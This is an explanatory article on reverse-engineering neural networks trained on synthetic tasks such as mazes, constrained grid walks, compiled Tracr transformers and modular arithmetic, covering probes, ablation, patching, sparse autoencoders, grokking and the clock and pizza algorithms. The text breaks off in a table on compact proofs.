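# Grid worlds, mazes and algorithmic tasks as testbeds for reverse-engineering neural networks

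## What does it mean to reverse-engineer a network on a synthetic task?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies the computations inside trained neural networks. People write the program that trains a network, but not the procedure that the trained network carries out. That procedure is encoded in the weights, the thousands or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and people cannot read it directly from them. Recovering it is called reverse-engineering because it resembles turning a compiled computer program back into source code, a comparison that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) also makes.

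Much of this research uses synthetic tasks, which are problems that a computer program can generate in any quantity, with rules and correct answers that the researchers know completely. Examples include addition modulo a prime, in which totals wrap around like hours on a clock, and finding a path through a maze. To reverse-engineer a network on such a task, researchers train it on examples, check that it gives correct answers, and then work out from its internals how it gets them. The network may have learned a standard method or a new one.

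### A small maze and some ways to solve it

A grid world is an environment made of square cells, in which an agent or a path moves between neighbouring cells. A maze is a grid in which open passages join some neighbouring cells and walls separate the others. Mathematically, it is a graph whose nodes are the cells and whose edges are the open passages, so a wall is a missing edge. Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023) store mazes in this form, as sub-graphs of a rectangular lattice, in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*.

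Here is a maze of nine cells, each named by its row from the top and then its column from the left.

```
(0,0)---(0,1)---(0,2)
                  |
(1,0)---(1,1)---(1,2)
  |       |       |
(2,0)   (2,1)   (2,2)
```

A 3×3 grid has twelve pairs of neighbouring cells. In this maze, eight pairs are connected and four are separated by a wall. The eight connections reach every cell without forming a loop, so the maze is a spanning tree of the grid. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (2021) describes a generator that produces mazes of this type by starting with the full grid and searching for a subset of its connections that forms a spanning tree.

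Because the maze has no loops, exactly one route without backtracking joins any two cells. The route from (0,0) to (2,0) passes through (0,1), (0,2), (1,2), (1,1) and (1,0), taking six steps even though the target is only two cells below the start. Only two of those steps involve a choice. The route goes left at both (1,2) and (1,1), where going down would lead to dead ends at (2,2) and (2,1) respectively.

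An algorithm is a procedure of definite steps that gives the right answer on every valid input. Breadth-first search is an algorithm for solving mazes. It labels the start 0, the start's neighbours 1, their unlabelled neighbours 2, and so on until the target has a label (here 6), then traces the route back from the target by following the labels down to 0. A different algorithm repeatedly removes dead ends, which are cells other than the start and the target with only one open neighbour, until none remain. On this maze, a single pass removes (2,1) and (2,2), leaving the route.

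A heuristic is a shortcut that gives right answers on common cases without carrying out the full algorithm. One such rule is "at a fork, move sideways towards the target's column". It solves the example because left is correct at both forks. If we close the connection between (1,0) and (2,0) and open one between (2,1) and (2,0), the route still has six steps but turns down at (1,1). Both algorithms still work, but the rule now leads into a dead end at (1,0).

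*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (2024) points out that classical algorithms guarantee correctness on abstract inputs of any size, while common network architectures are fragile when the size or structure of the input changes. Testing a network on unusual mazes can therefore reveal that it relies on a heuristic. However, breadth-first search and dead-end deletion return the same path on every loop-free maze, so an observer cannot tell which of the two a network is running from its answers to such mazes, however many are tested, and has to look at its intermediate steps.

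### From a list of connections to a path

Most of the networks studied this way are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a score for every possible next token. For a maze, the sequence lists the connections between cells, the start and the target, typically with one token for each cell. The network then produces the path one cell at a time, and each new cell is added to the input for the next prediction.

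The first stage is the embedding, a table that converts each token into a learned vector (a list of numbers). Each position in the sequence now has its own running vector, the residual stream. Every layer of the network reads these vectors and adds something to them; no layer overwrites them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this out as a sum, which in words (and leaving aside some rescaling) is:

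final vector = embedding + the attention output and feed-forward output of every layer

A last table converts the final vector into scores for the next token. Because the structure is additive, researchers can ask how much each component contributed to a prediction.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For every position, a head compares a "query" vector computed there with "key" vectors computed at that position and the earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix the information it copies from those positions. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies from is separable from what it copies, and researchers can study the two one at a time. The feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately, through a nonlinear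 function.

So when the path in the example has reached (1,2), the scores for the next cell depend on the vector at that last position. For (1,1) to score above (2,2) for a good reason, earlier layers must have added information to that vector about the connections, the target and what lies beyond the fork.

A recurrent network applies the same block of weights repeatedly to a stored state, whereas an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. Recurrent maze solvers usually receive the maze as a picture, and information spreads a little further across it on each pass. If it spread by one connection per pass, a signal from the target in the example would need six passes to reach the start. For a larger maze, which would need more passes, researchers can run the network for longer.

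### Tools for looking inside

The simplest tool is the linear probe. Researchers run the network on many mazes, record its activations (the numbers it computes) at one point in the network, and fit a linear formula that uses them to predict a fact about the maze. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) fits one probe for each side of each cell and applies them all to the activation vector at the token that opens the path. A dot product above 0.5 between the vector and a probe counts as a wall.

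A 3×3 maze needs 36 probes in each layer, one for each side of each cell, and their accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. Twelve of the 36 sides lie on the outer border, where there is always a wall. If the maze is a spanning tree, eight of its twelve inner boundaries are open, so always guessing "open" for those is right two-thirds of the time. A flexible enough probe can also fit meaningless labels, so Barez and colleagues recommend training a control probe on random labels and comparing the two accuracies.

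Ablation means disabling part of the network, for instance by setting a head's output to zero, and checking whether the network's output gets worse. If the path in the example now went from (0,0) straight through the wall to (1,0), that head was contributing some information about walls. An unchanged path would be only weak evidence that the head contributed nothing, since another component might supply the same information.

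In activation patching, researchers replace activations from one run with those from another. For instance, they can run the network on both versions of the example maze, copy one head's output from the altered maze into the run on the original, and see whether the path now turns down at (1,1) instead of continuing left. They measure the effect as the difference in a score, such as the margin of (1,0) over (2,1), between the unpatched and patched runs.

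A probe finds only what a researcher thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody specified in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, with penalties for reconstruction error and for the features' total activity. Researchers use it because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks pack more features into a vector than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and single numbers in the vector mean little. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) rewrote vectors of 512 numbers with a dictionary four times that size. In one of their two transformers, where about 21 features were active at a time, they found a single feature for each connection, such as one for (0,0)-(0,1) and another for (0,1)-(0,2).

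Researchers can also read the weights directly, without running the network on any maze. The product of two of a head's weight matrices determines what the head writes when it copies from a given token. Spies and colleagues applied such products to the cell embeddings. In their other transformer, one head responded mainly to cells whose row and column add up to an even number, and two others responded mainly to cells where the sum is odd. Any two neighbouring cells include one of each kind, so together these heads can pick up both ends of any connection.

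### Decodable, used, understood

None of these tools reveals an algorithm by itself, and descriptions of their results often claim more than the results show. In a pilot study reported in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) found that roughly half of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, though the count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes". It helps to distinguish three claims.

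The weakest claim is that a fact can be decoded from the network. Ivanitskiy and colleagues used probes to reconstruct the walls of entire mazes, with some errors, from a single vector in an early layer of their best model. They left ablations and other interventions to future work, so the probing results don't show whether the path depended on this information. A vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

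Testing the stronger claim that the network uses the fact requires an intervention. Spies and colleagues switched on the feature for a connection that the maze did not contain, and in many cases the network produced the path that would have been correct if the connection had been there. In the example, switching on a feature for (0,0)-(1,0) should shorten the path from six steps to two, a specific result that the network would be unlikely to produce by accident.

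A network can use a component to a greater or lesser degree. A component is necessary if the behaviour gets worse without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour when the rest of the network is neutralised. Patching that changes the output shows that researchers have found one way to control the behaviour. As Joshi and colleagues argue, it does not show that this is the only way, or that the network relies on it in ordinary operation.

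Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three language models of seven to eight billion parameters. One set of heads looked like an excellent candidate for handling clock-time arithmetic. Ablating it damaged the answers, its activations contained readable information about the task, and restoring the leading head's activations over the question repaired 82% of the damage. But when Quirke moved the heads' activations from an addition question into a subtraction question, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, less than the 1.338 rise in a control where both questions asked for the same operation. The transplant had moved general context and nothing specific to addition. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about eight of fifteen combinations of model and task, so transferable states may well exist elsewhere.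 The maze equivalent would be a patch that appears to move one connection but also moves much of the other maze.

The strongest claim is that the network's whole algorithm is known. Knowing all the weights is not enough, because they determine every output but explain nothing. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) offers a reason: an algorithm should be a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that implement it, and one can require that the description's size stay below some chosen function of the program's size. Breadth-first search fits in a dozen lines of code, whereas the maze transformers of Spies and colleagues have about 19 million parameters each.

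Besides being short, the description has to match what happens inside the network, which researchers can test with a method called causal scrubbing. Suppose the hypothesis is that some component stores only the distance from the start to (1,1), which is 4 in the example. Then replacing its activations with those from any other maze in which that distance is 4 should leave the path unchanged. Few accounts meet this standard. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit (the subset of components said to carry out a computation) typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of behaviour, so a second mechanism could account for much of the rest.

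There may also be no succinct algorithm to find. A network that relies on many heuristics could have no faithful description much shorter than its weights. Failure on unfamiliar mazes is the usual sign of this, but it can have other causes. One of the two transformers that Spies and colleagues studied failed on mazes with more connections than those in its training data. Yet when they added a connection by activating its feature inside the network, without lengthening the input, the path changed correctly in 35% of cases. At least part of the failure came from how the model encodes token positions and had little to do with how it solves mazes.

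## Why use a task whose rules are completely known?

Before training a network on a synthetic task, researchers can use the task's rules to list the facts the network ought to represent. For a maze, these include the connections, the start, the target and the distance between any two cells. If they then find activity that seems to represent some fact, they can check it against the list. They have no such independent list for most of what a language model does, because nobody can write down the correct intermediate steps.

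Researchers can also generate as much data as they need, sometimes including every possible example. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained small transformers on a task in which two names appear, one of them appears again, and the network has to give the other. With six names there are only 60 possible inputs, and every training batch contained all of them.

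Researchers can also make pairs of inputs that differ in exactly one fact, such as two mazes that differ in one connection. Activation patching depends on such pairs, since any difference between the two runs must come from that fact. Replacing a word in ordinary text tends to change several things at once. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a fixed set of altered inputs so that researchers can compare methods on the same interventions.

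If researchers know the process that generates the data, they can calculate the best possible predictions, which nobody can do for ordinary text. They can then tell whether more training could improve a network. Small networks also take little compute to retrain from a new random seed (which sets the random choices in training), so researchers can check whether a finding reflects the task or just one lucky run. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) found in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that the seed affects how well a transformer handles inputs longer than those it trained on.

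### Walks with a fixed endpoint

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes a grid-world task simple enough to work out by hand. A walker starts at the origin of an open grid, takes T = 20 steps (left, right, up or down) and must end at a fixed point. All such paths are equally likely. The networks train on the first eight moves of these walks, predicting each move from the ones before it. They never receive the walker's coordinates, (x, y).

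Suppose the walker has to return to the origin and is at (2,0) after eight steps. It could have taken any of 3,136 routes there, but the route doesn't affect what comes next. The probability of a move is the share of the remaining paths back to the origin that begin with it, and those paths depend only on where the walker is and how many steps it has left. The time and position (t, x, y) are therefore a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the input that keeps everything relevant to predicting the future.

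The probabilities are easiest to find in diagonal coordinates, u = x + y and v = x − y. Every move changes both u and v by exactly 1, and the two changes are independent. At (2,0), u and v are both 2, and 12 steps remain. u returns to 0 only if 7 of its 12 remaining changes are −1 and 5 are +1. All orders are equally likely, so the next change is −1 with probability 7/12, and the same holds for v. Moving left lowers both u and v, so its probability is 7/12 × 7/12 = 49/144.

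The general formula is:

Pr(move) = ¼ (1 + μΔu)(1 + νΔv)

Here Δu and Δv are the move's changes to u and v. The number μ is the average change in u per step that the walker still needs to finish at the endpoint, and ν is the same for v. In the example, μ = ν = −2/12 = −1/6.

| Move | Δu | Δv | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −1 | ¼ × 7/6 × 7/6 = 49/144 |
| Right | +1 | +1 | ¼ × 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/144 |
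| Up | +1 | −1 | ¼ × 5/6 × 7/6 = 35/144 |
| Down | −1 | +1 | ¼ × 7/6 × 5/6 = 35/144 |

Even these probabilities are only slightly better than guessing. Giving every move a probability of ¼ results in an average loss of 2 bits at this point, compared with 1.96 bits for the correct probabilities. A network that ignored its input would look almost as good as a perfect one to anyone who did not know the minimum possible loss. The researchers calculated this minimum exactly by counting paths, and all 36 of their transformers came within 0.014% of it.

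That result does not show that the transformers keep track of position, because a large enough network could have memorised the right probabilities for each opening. There are at most 65,536 possible openings of eight moves, and training drew about 179 million samples from them. Evidence that the transformers track position therefore has to come from inside the network. Other tasks rule out memorisation. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) describes one with K! possible hidden rules, or about 3.6 million for K = 10, which is too many to memorise, although researchers can still calculate the correct probabilities.

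### What the walker networks learned

The researchers trained 12 transformer designs on each of three variants of the task. The "looper" returns to the origin, as in the example. The "double-endpoint" walker finishes at (−4,0) or (4,0) with equal probability, and the input does not show which. If it is at (2,0) after eight steps, it has about a 93% chance of finishing at (4,0), and the best prediction weights the formula for each endpoint by that endpoint's probability. The "obstacled" walker returns to the origin but cannot enter (±1,0) or (±3,0). The formula does not work for this variant, so a computer has to count the remaining paths.

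In all three variants, the transformers work in two stages. The first attention layer computes time and position. It gives nearly equal weight to every move so far and averages the vectors it copies from them. Opposite moves have opposite vectors, so a step left cancels a step right. For three steps right, one left, two up and two down, the average is (3 − 1)/8 = 0.25 to the right and 0 upwards, which is the position (2,0) divided by the time, 8. Another part of the layer's output depends only on the time t and roughly follows log t.

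A linear probe can read x/t, y/t and log t from the residual stream at this point. To find out how much else the activation vector contains, the researchers also fitted a formula that predicts the whole vector from these three numbers. After they averaged the vectors from different routes to the same time and position, the formula accounted for 86 to 99% of the variance, so the averaged vectors contain little else.

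The feed-forward layer then turns the coordinates into probabilities for the next move, which contain less information than the coordinates. For instance, a looper at the origin moves in each direction with probability ¼ whether it has taken four steps or six, even though it has more steps left after four.

The researchers compared the variants using a similarity score that equals 1 when two networks arrange the same states in the same shape, regardless of rotation or overall scale. After the first attention layer, networks trained on different variants scored 0.95 to 0.97, as high as networks of different designs trained on the same variant. One-layer networks trained on the obstacled walker scored lower, though never below 0.72. After the feed-forward layer, the similarity between those networks and the looper networks dropped from 0.82 to 0.43. So the transformers compute nearly the same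 coordinates for every task and specialise afterwards.

The obstacles also make it possible to test whether the networks keep more information than they need for the next prediction. At (0,0), (2,0) and (−2,0), obstacles block both sideways moves, so the walker goes up or down with equal probability. A network that kept only the information needed to predict the next move could treat these three cells as one. After the first attention layer, however, the coordinates that separate them still explained the activations well. The researchers attribute this to attention averaging the moves, which gives the position with almost no extra computation, whether or not the next prediction needs it.

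They also trained 60 recurrent networks, which reached practically the same loss (the worst was 0.25% above the minimum). Probes could read time and position from these networks too, but the three coordinates accounted for only 48 to 79% of the variance in their stored states, with the rest mixed in, and no separate position stage appeared. Someone who studied only the transformers might conclude that the task itself produces such a stage. The researchers trained only one network per design, so they cannot say how much the results vary between seeds. They also did not test the networks on walks unlike those in training.

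### Networks with a known algorithm inside

In the walker study, the researchers knew the correct predictions but had to discover how the networks made them. An interpretability method is easier to test on a network whose algorithm is already known, and one way to get such a network is to build it.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. One example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Given the input x, a, c, x, a feed-forward layer marks each x with 1 and everything else with 0. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. (The walker transformers learned much the same averaging in training.) The compiler reserves a separate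 place in the residual stream for each variable, so researchers know exactly what a probe ought to find.

Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. Most are zero, no features overlap, and the networks often have more layers than they need, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" program worked as well with six dimensions as with the original 14. A compressed sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but it seemed to store each number's target position in a different format from the original. The compiler's labels then no longer gave an exact description of the network, which is what compiling it was meant to provide.

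In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train a new transformer to match the compiled one internally. They apply the same activation patch to both transformers and penalise any difference between the outputs. They also patch components that should play no part, and penalise any change in the answer. This gave them 85 transformers with realistic weights and a planted circuit, plus one based on a circuit from a language model.

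These circuits helped to distinguish between methods that earlier comparisons could not tell apart. On 16 of the transformers, ACDC, which uses interventions to decide which connections between components to keep, clearly beat a method that learns which components to switch off. A third method, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of interventions, did poorly. But Gupta and colleagues noticed that their training procedure had left these transformers with very small gradients, so the third method may have failed because of how they built the benchmark.

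Planted circuits can also serve as training data. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 25 cases to recognise which connections belong to a circuit, then tested it on 16 others. Its median score was 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers, so they could not have built the same kind of training set from those models.

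*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 of the planted circuits to test whether AI agents can explain what the components do. The best agents assigned 79% of components to the right one of five roles and identified 83% of the tasks, although their written descriptions of components scored at most 0.59 out of 1. Khan and colleagues left out two tasks with famous circuits from real language models because an agent might simply recall the published explanation.

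Compilation can also produce two transformers that give identical answers by different methods. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compiles two programs for the rule "the previous token is a and the current token is b". They agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four tokens. At four intermediate steps, the directions that the compiler had used predicted the effect of an ablation on unseen sequences with an error below 10⁻¹⁵, while every incorrect pair of named directions had an error of at least 0.67. At the final output, however, 500 random pairs all did as well as the correct one. An intervention in the wrong place can therefore fail to distinguish a true account from a false one, even in a compiled network.

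Researchers can plant features as well as circuits. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of sparse autoencoder the correct number of features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the types recovered 7 to 9% of the features while reproducing about 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth type recovered 43% of the features. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides more synthetic data for such tests and measures how many distinct true features an autoencoder has found.

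### Does a tidy task make a tidy network?

One objection is that networks trained on clean, narrow tasks may be unusually easy to understand, and Adhikari's results support it. A transformer with one layer and two attention heads solved the name puzzle perfectly. One head contributes roughly the sum of the vectors for the two names, and the other contributes roughly the correct name's vector minus the incorrect one's, so the incorrect name cancels out. Khan and colleagues note that GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has a circuit of 26 heads for the same puzzle in English sentences. Adhikari suggests that language models need more complicated circuits because they learn many tasks at once. That is plausible, but the two networks also differ in size, and the small one's inputs follow a fixed six-token template instead of being natural sentences, so the comparison can't identify the cause.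 It does show that a small network and a language model can use different circuits for the same problem.

However, knowing a task's rules completely does not guarantee that a network trained on it will be easy to interpret. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover programs from compiled transformer weights, and its output was equivalent to the original program in more than 70% of cases. Huang and colleagues attempted the harder job of extracting programs from small transformers that had learned their tasks by ordinary training. They trained the transformers on short inputs, tested on inputs up to about three times as long, and counted an extracted program as successful if it matched the transformer on at least 90% of inputs.

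They trained transformers that could handle the longer inputs on eight algorithmic tasks, and they extracted a program for every task. One transformer, which finds the most frequent character in a string, translated literally into more than 16 million lines of code, which they reduced to three. On three other tasks, the transformers failed on longer inputs and the extraction failed too. The pattern was weaker for formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), where extraction worked for nine of the 14 transformers that generalised and none of the three that did not. Some failures may be due to the extraction method, which first has to simplify parts of the network. Still, the networks were similar in size and all trained on simple tasks, yet one yielded a three-line program and others yielded nothing recognisable, so the simplicity of the task cannot be the whole explanation.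 The walker study supports this conclusion, because its transformers and recurrent networks learned identical tasks but only the transformers had a separate stage for position.

The objection limits what we can conclude from a method's success. Lindner and colleagues call a test on compiled transformers a minimum bar. A method that passes may still fail on a language model, which carries out many tasks with overlapping features. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small transformers will not give faithful results on large ones. This is usually reasonable, but the trouble they had with gradients shows that a benchmark can cause failures that would not occur elsewhere.

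A small example can prove that something is possible in neural networks without showing that it is common. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) draws this distinction for transformers of two to three million parameters that update probabilities almost exactly according to Bayes' rule. The paper treats the result as a lower bound on what transformers can do. Finding out whether large language models work the same way requires separate experiments on those models.

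## How complete can an explanation of a learned algorithm be?

The most complete explanations so far are of networks trained on arithmetic. The standard example is addition modulo a prime p, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113. The input consists of a, b and an equals sign, and the network scores each answer c from 0 to 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

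### Addition as rotation

The network turns numbers into angles. With p = 5, the numbers 0 to 4 would be evenly spaced around a circle, at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and removing a full turn of 360° is the same as subtracting 5. For 3 + 4, the angles 216° and 288° add up to 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the position of 2, and 2 is the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

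The network does not store the angles themselves. It stores each number as a point on the circle, with a cosine and a sine as coordinates, so it needs some trigonometry to add them. The embedding supplies the points, which are (−0.81, −0.59) for 3 and (0.31, −0.95) for 4. Attention and the feed-forward layer then multiply these coordinates and combine the products. If A and B are the two angles:

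cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59

These are the coordinates of the point at 144°. Finally, the output weights compare this point with the position of every candidate c:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The frequency k is how many times the numbers 0 to p − 1 go around the circle, which is once in this example. The cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the correct answer always scores highest.

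| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

In this example, the correct answer scores 0.69 higher than the nearest wrong answers. With p = 113, the numbers are only about 3.2° apart on the circle, so the nearest wrong answers score cos(2π/113) = 0.9985 and the margin shrinks to 0.0015. The network could magnify this margin with very large weights, but the training procedure penalises those. Changing k doesn't help, because it only reorders the numbers around the circle, which puts different wrong answers next to the right one.

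However, each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so adding several frequencies separates the right answer from all of them. The trained network uses five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 places away on either side, would score 2.59. The numbers immediately next to the right answer would score −1.97.

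### How much of the network does this explain?

Nanda and colleagues compared the formula with the network at several points. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward layer, a simple function of a single frequency explains at least 85% of the variance. Replacing these neurons' activations with the values of those functions raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy.

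The ablations are more convincing, because they test whether the network uses what the formula describes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss a lot. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the part of the scores that the formula leaves out was slightly hurting performance. When the researchers removed the ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) through which the feed-forward layer affects the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

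Even this explanation leaves 79 neurons without a good description. It also requires the network to multiply cosines and sines, while the neurons can only add up their inputs and set negative totals to zero (ReLU). Measurements show that the layer produces approximately the right products, but the explanation doesn't show why this follows from the weights.

### Sudden late generalisation

The network soon answered all its training pairs correctly but still did badly on the others. It got nearly all of those right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Judging by its answers alone, the network seems to learn nothing for thousands of passes and then suddenly learn the task.

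Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could see what happened during the delay. They tracked the restricted loss, which is the network's error when only the five key frequencies remain in its scores, and the excluded loss, which is its error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs, and the excluded loss fell because memorisation did not depend on the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was switching to the rotation algorithm, although its test results had not improved yet.

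The test loss dropped suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost what it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, the penalty on large weights, because the rotation algorithm works with smaller weights than memorising requires. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and with enough training data the delay disappeared. The restricted loss can be calculated only in retrospect, because it depends on the frequencies that the finished network uses, and they had no way to predict when the drop would come.

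### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks add differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and call the rotation algorithm the "clock". The clock relies on attention for multiplication. When they fixed the attention weights so that attention could only average its inputs, the network learned another algorithm, the "pizza".

The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. With p = 5, three pairs add up to 2: 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 3 + 4. Their midpoints lie at 72° on the rim, at 72° and 0.31 from the centre, and at 252° and 0.81 from the centre. Since 252° is directly opposite 72°, all three are on one line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It has to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on, which requires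 an absolute value, and two ReLU neurons can compute one exactly. The resulting score is:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The right answer therefore scores 0.81 for 3 + 4 but 0.31 for 0 + 2, whereas the clock formula gives it 1 in both cases. This difference can distinguish the algorithms even when both networks answer every question correctly. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the circles in the embeddings of the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy was 33% with one circle, because midpoints near the centre are hard to classify, and rose to 91% with three, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

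The researchers then varied how much of the normal attention a network kept. Networks with little attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm and those with more attention mostly learned the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock. Some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

Most of the networks did not arrange the numbers in circles, at least by the strict criterion that Zhong and colleagues used, and this is a larger problem for any general explanation. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers met the criterion, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the algorithms behind these for later work.

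Whether the clock and the pizza count as different algorithms depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The ordinary theorem implies that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 identify any number below 15. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer down to a roughly evenly spaced set of candidates. With p = 59 and a frequency of 15, the candidates are about four apart. Several groups together leave only one candidate. This description covers both algorithms, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing whether the network uses midpoints.

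### Two explanations of the same network

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two elements and can always be undone by combining the result with another element. Multiplication modulo p, leaving out zero, is another. Networks learn it too, but their embeddings seemed to use all frequencies instead of a few, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which researchers had arranged the numbers when analysing the networks. With p = 5, the powers of 2 run through 1, 2, 4 and 3 before returning to 1. Since 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², they can be multiplied by adding the exponents. The sum is 5, which is equivalent to 1 because the powers repeat every four steps, so the answer is 2¹, or 2. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the embeddings of a transformer trained with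 p = 113 use only a few frequencies, and the network multiplies by adding exponents around a circle.

Permutations form a more complicated group. There are 120 ways to reorder five cards, and a network can learn to predict the result of doing one reordering after another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that small networks without attention do this by looking up a matrix for each of the two permutations, multiplying the matrices, and comparing the product with the matrix for every possible answer. In modular addition the matrices would be rotations, so the clock is a special case. In their main network, the matching scores for two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the output. Using only these scores reduced the test loss by 70%.

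Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same type of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that it multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. In their account, neurons check where individual cards go. Suppose one neuron checks whether the card in position 5 ends up in position 1. The first permutation moves that card to some position x, and the second moves the card in some position y to position 1, so the card ends up in position 1 only if x = y. The first permutation contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on x, and the second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on y. The total is zero only if x = y. There are 25 pairs of starting and final positions, and together the checks on them identify the permutation.

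The neurons use ReLU, so a single neuron outputs zero whether its total is zero or negative. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would improve the network. When they made the change, the loss fell and accuracy stayed at 100%. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contributions reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both had no effect. They argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account equally well, because checking cards produces the same correlations. Two research groups thus disagreed about the algorithm even though the network was tiny, the task was perfectly understood and every possible input was available.

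### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test, which is whether an explanation helps to prove that the network is accurate with less computation than trying every input. A program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Where the explanation does not cover some part of the network, the program assumes that this part lowers accuracy as much as possible. The guarantee therefore holds even if the explanation is false, although it will be weak. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this test grades an explanation for both accuracy and simplicity.

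They tried it on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model's single attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to. In the sequence 10, 10, 10, 11, the 11 gets about 53% of the attention even though there are three 10s.

| Proof | How it uses the explanation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
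|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Not at all; it tries all 16.8 million sequences | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
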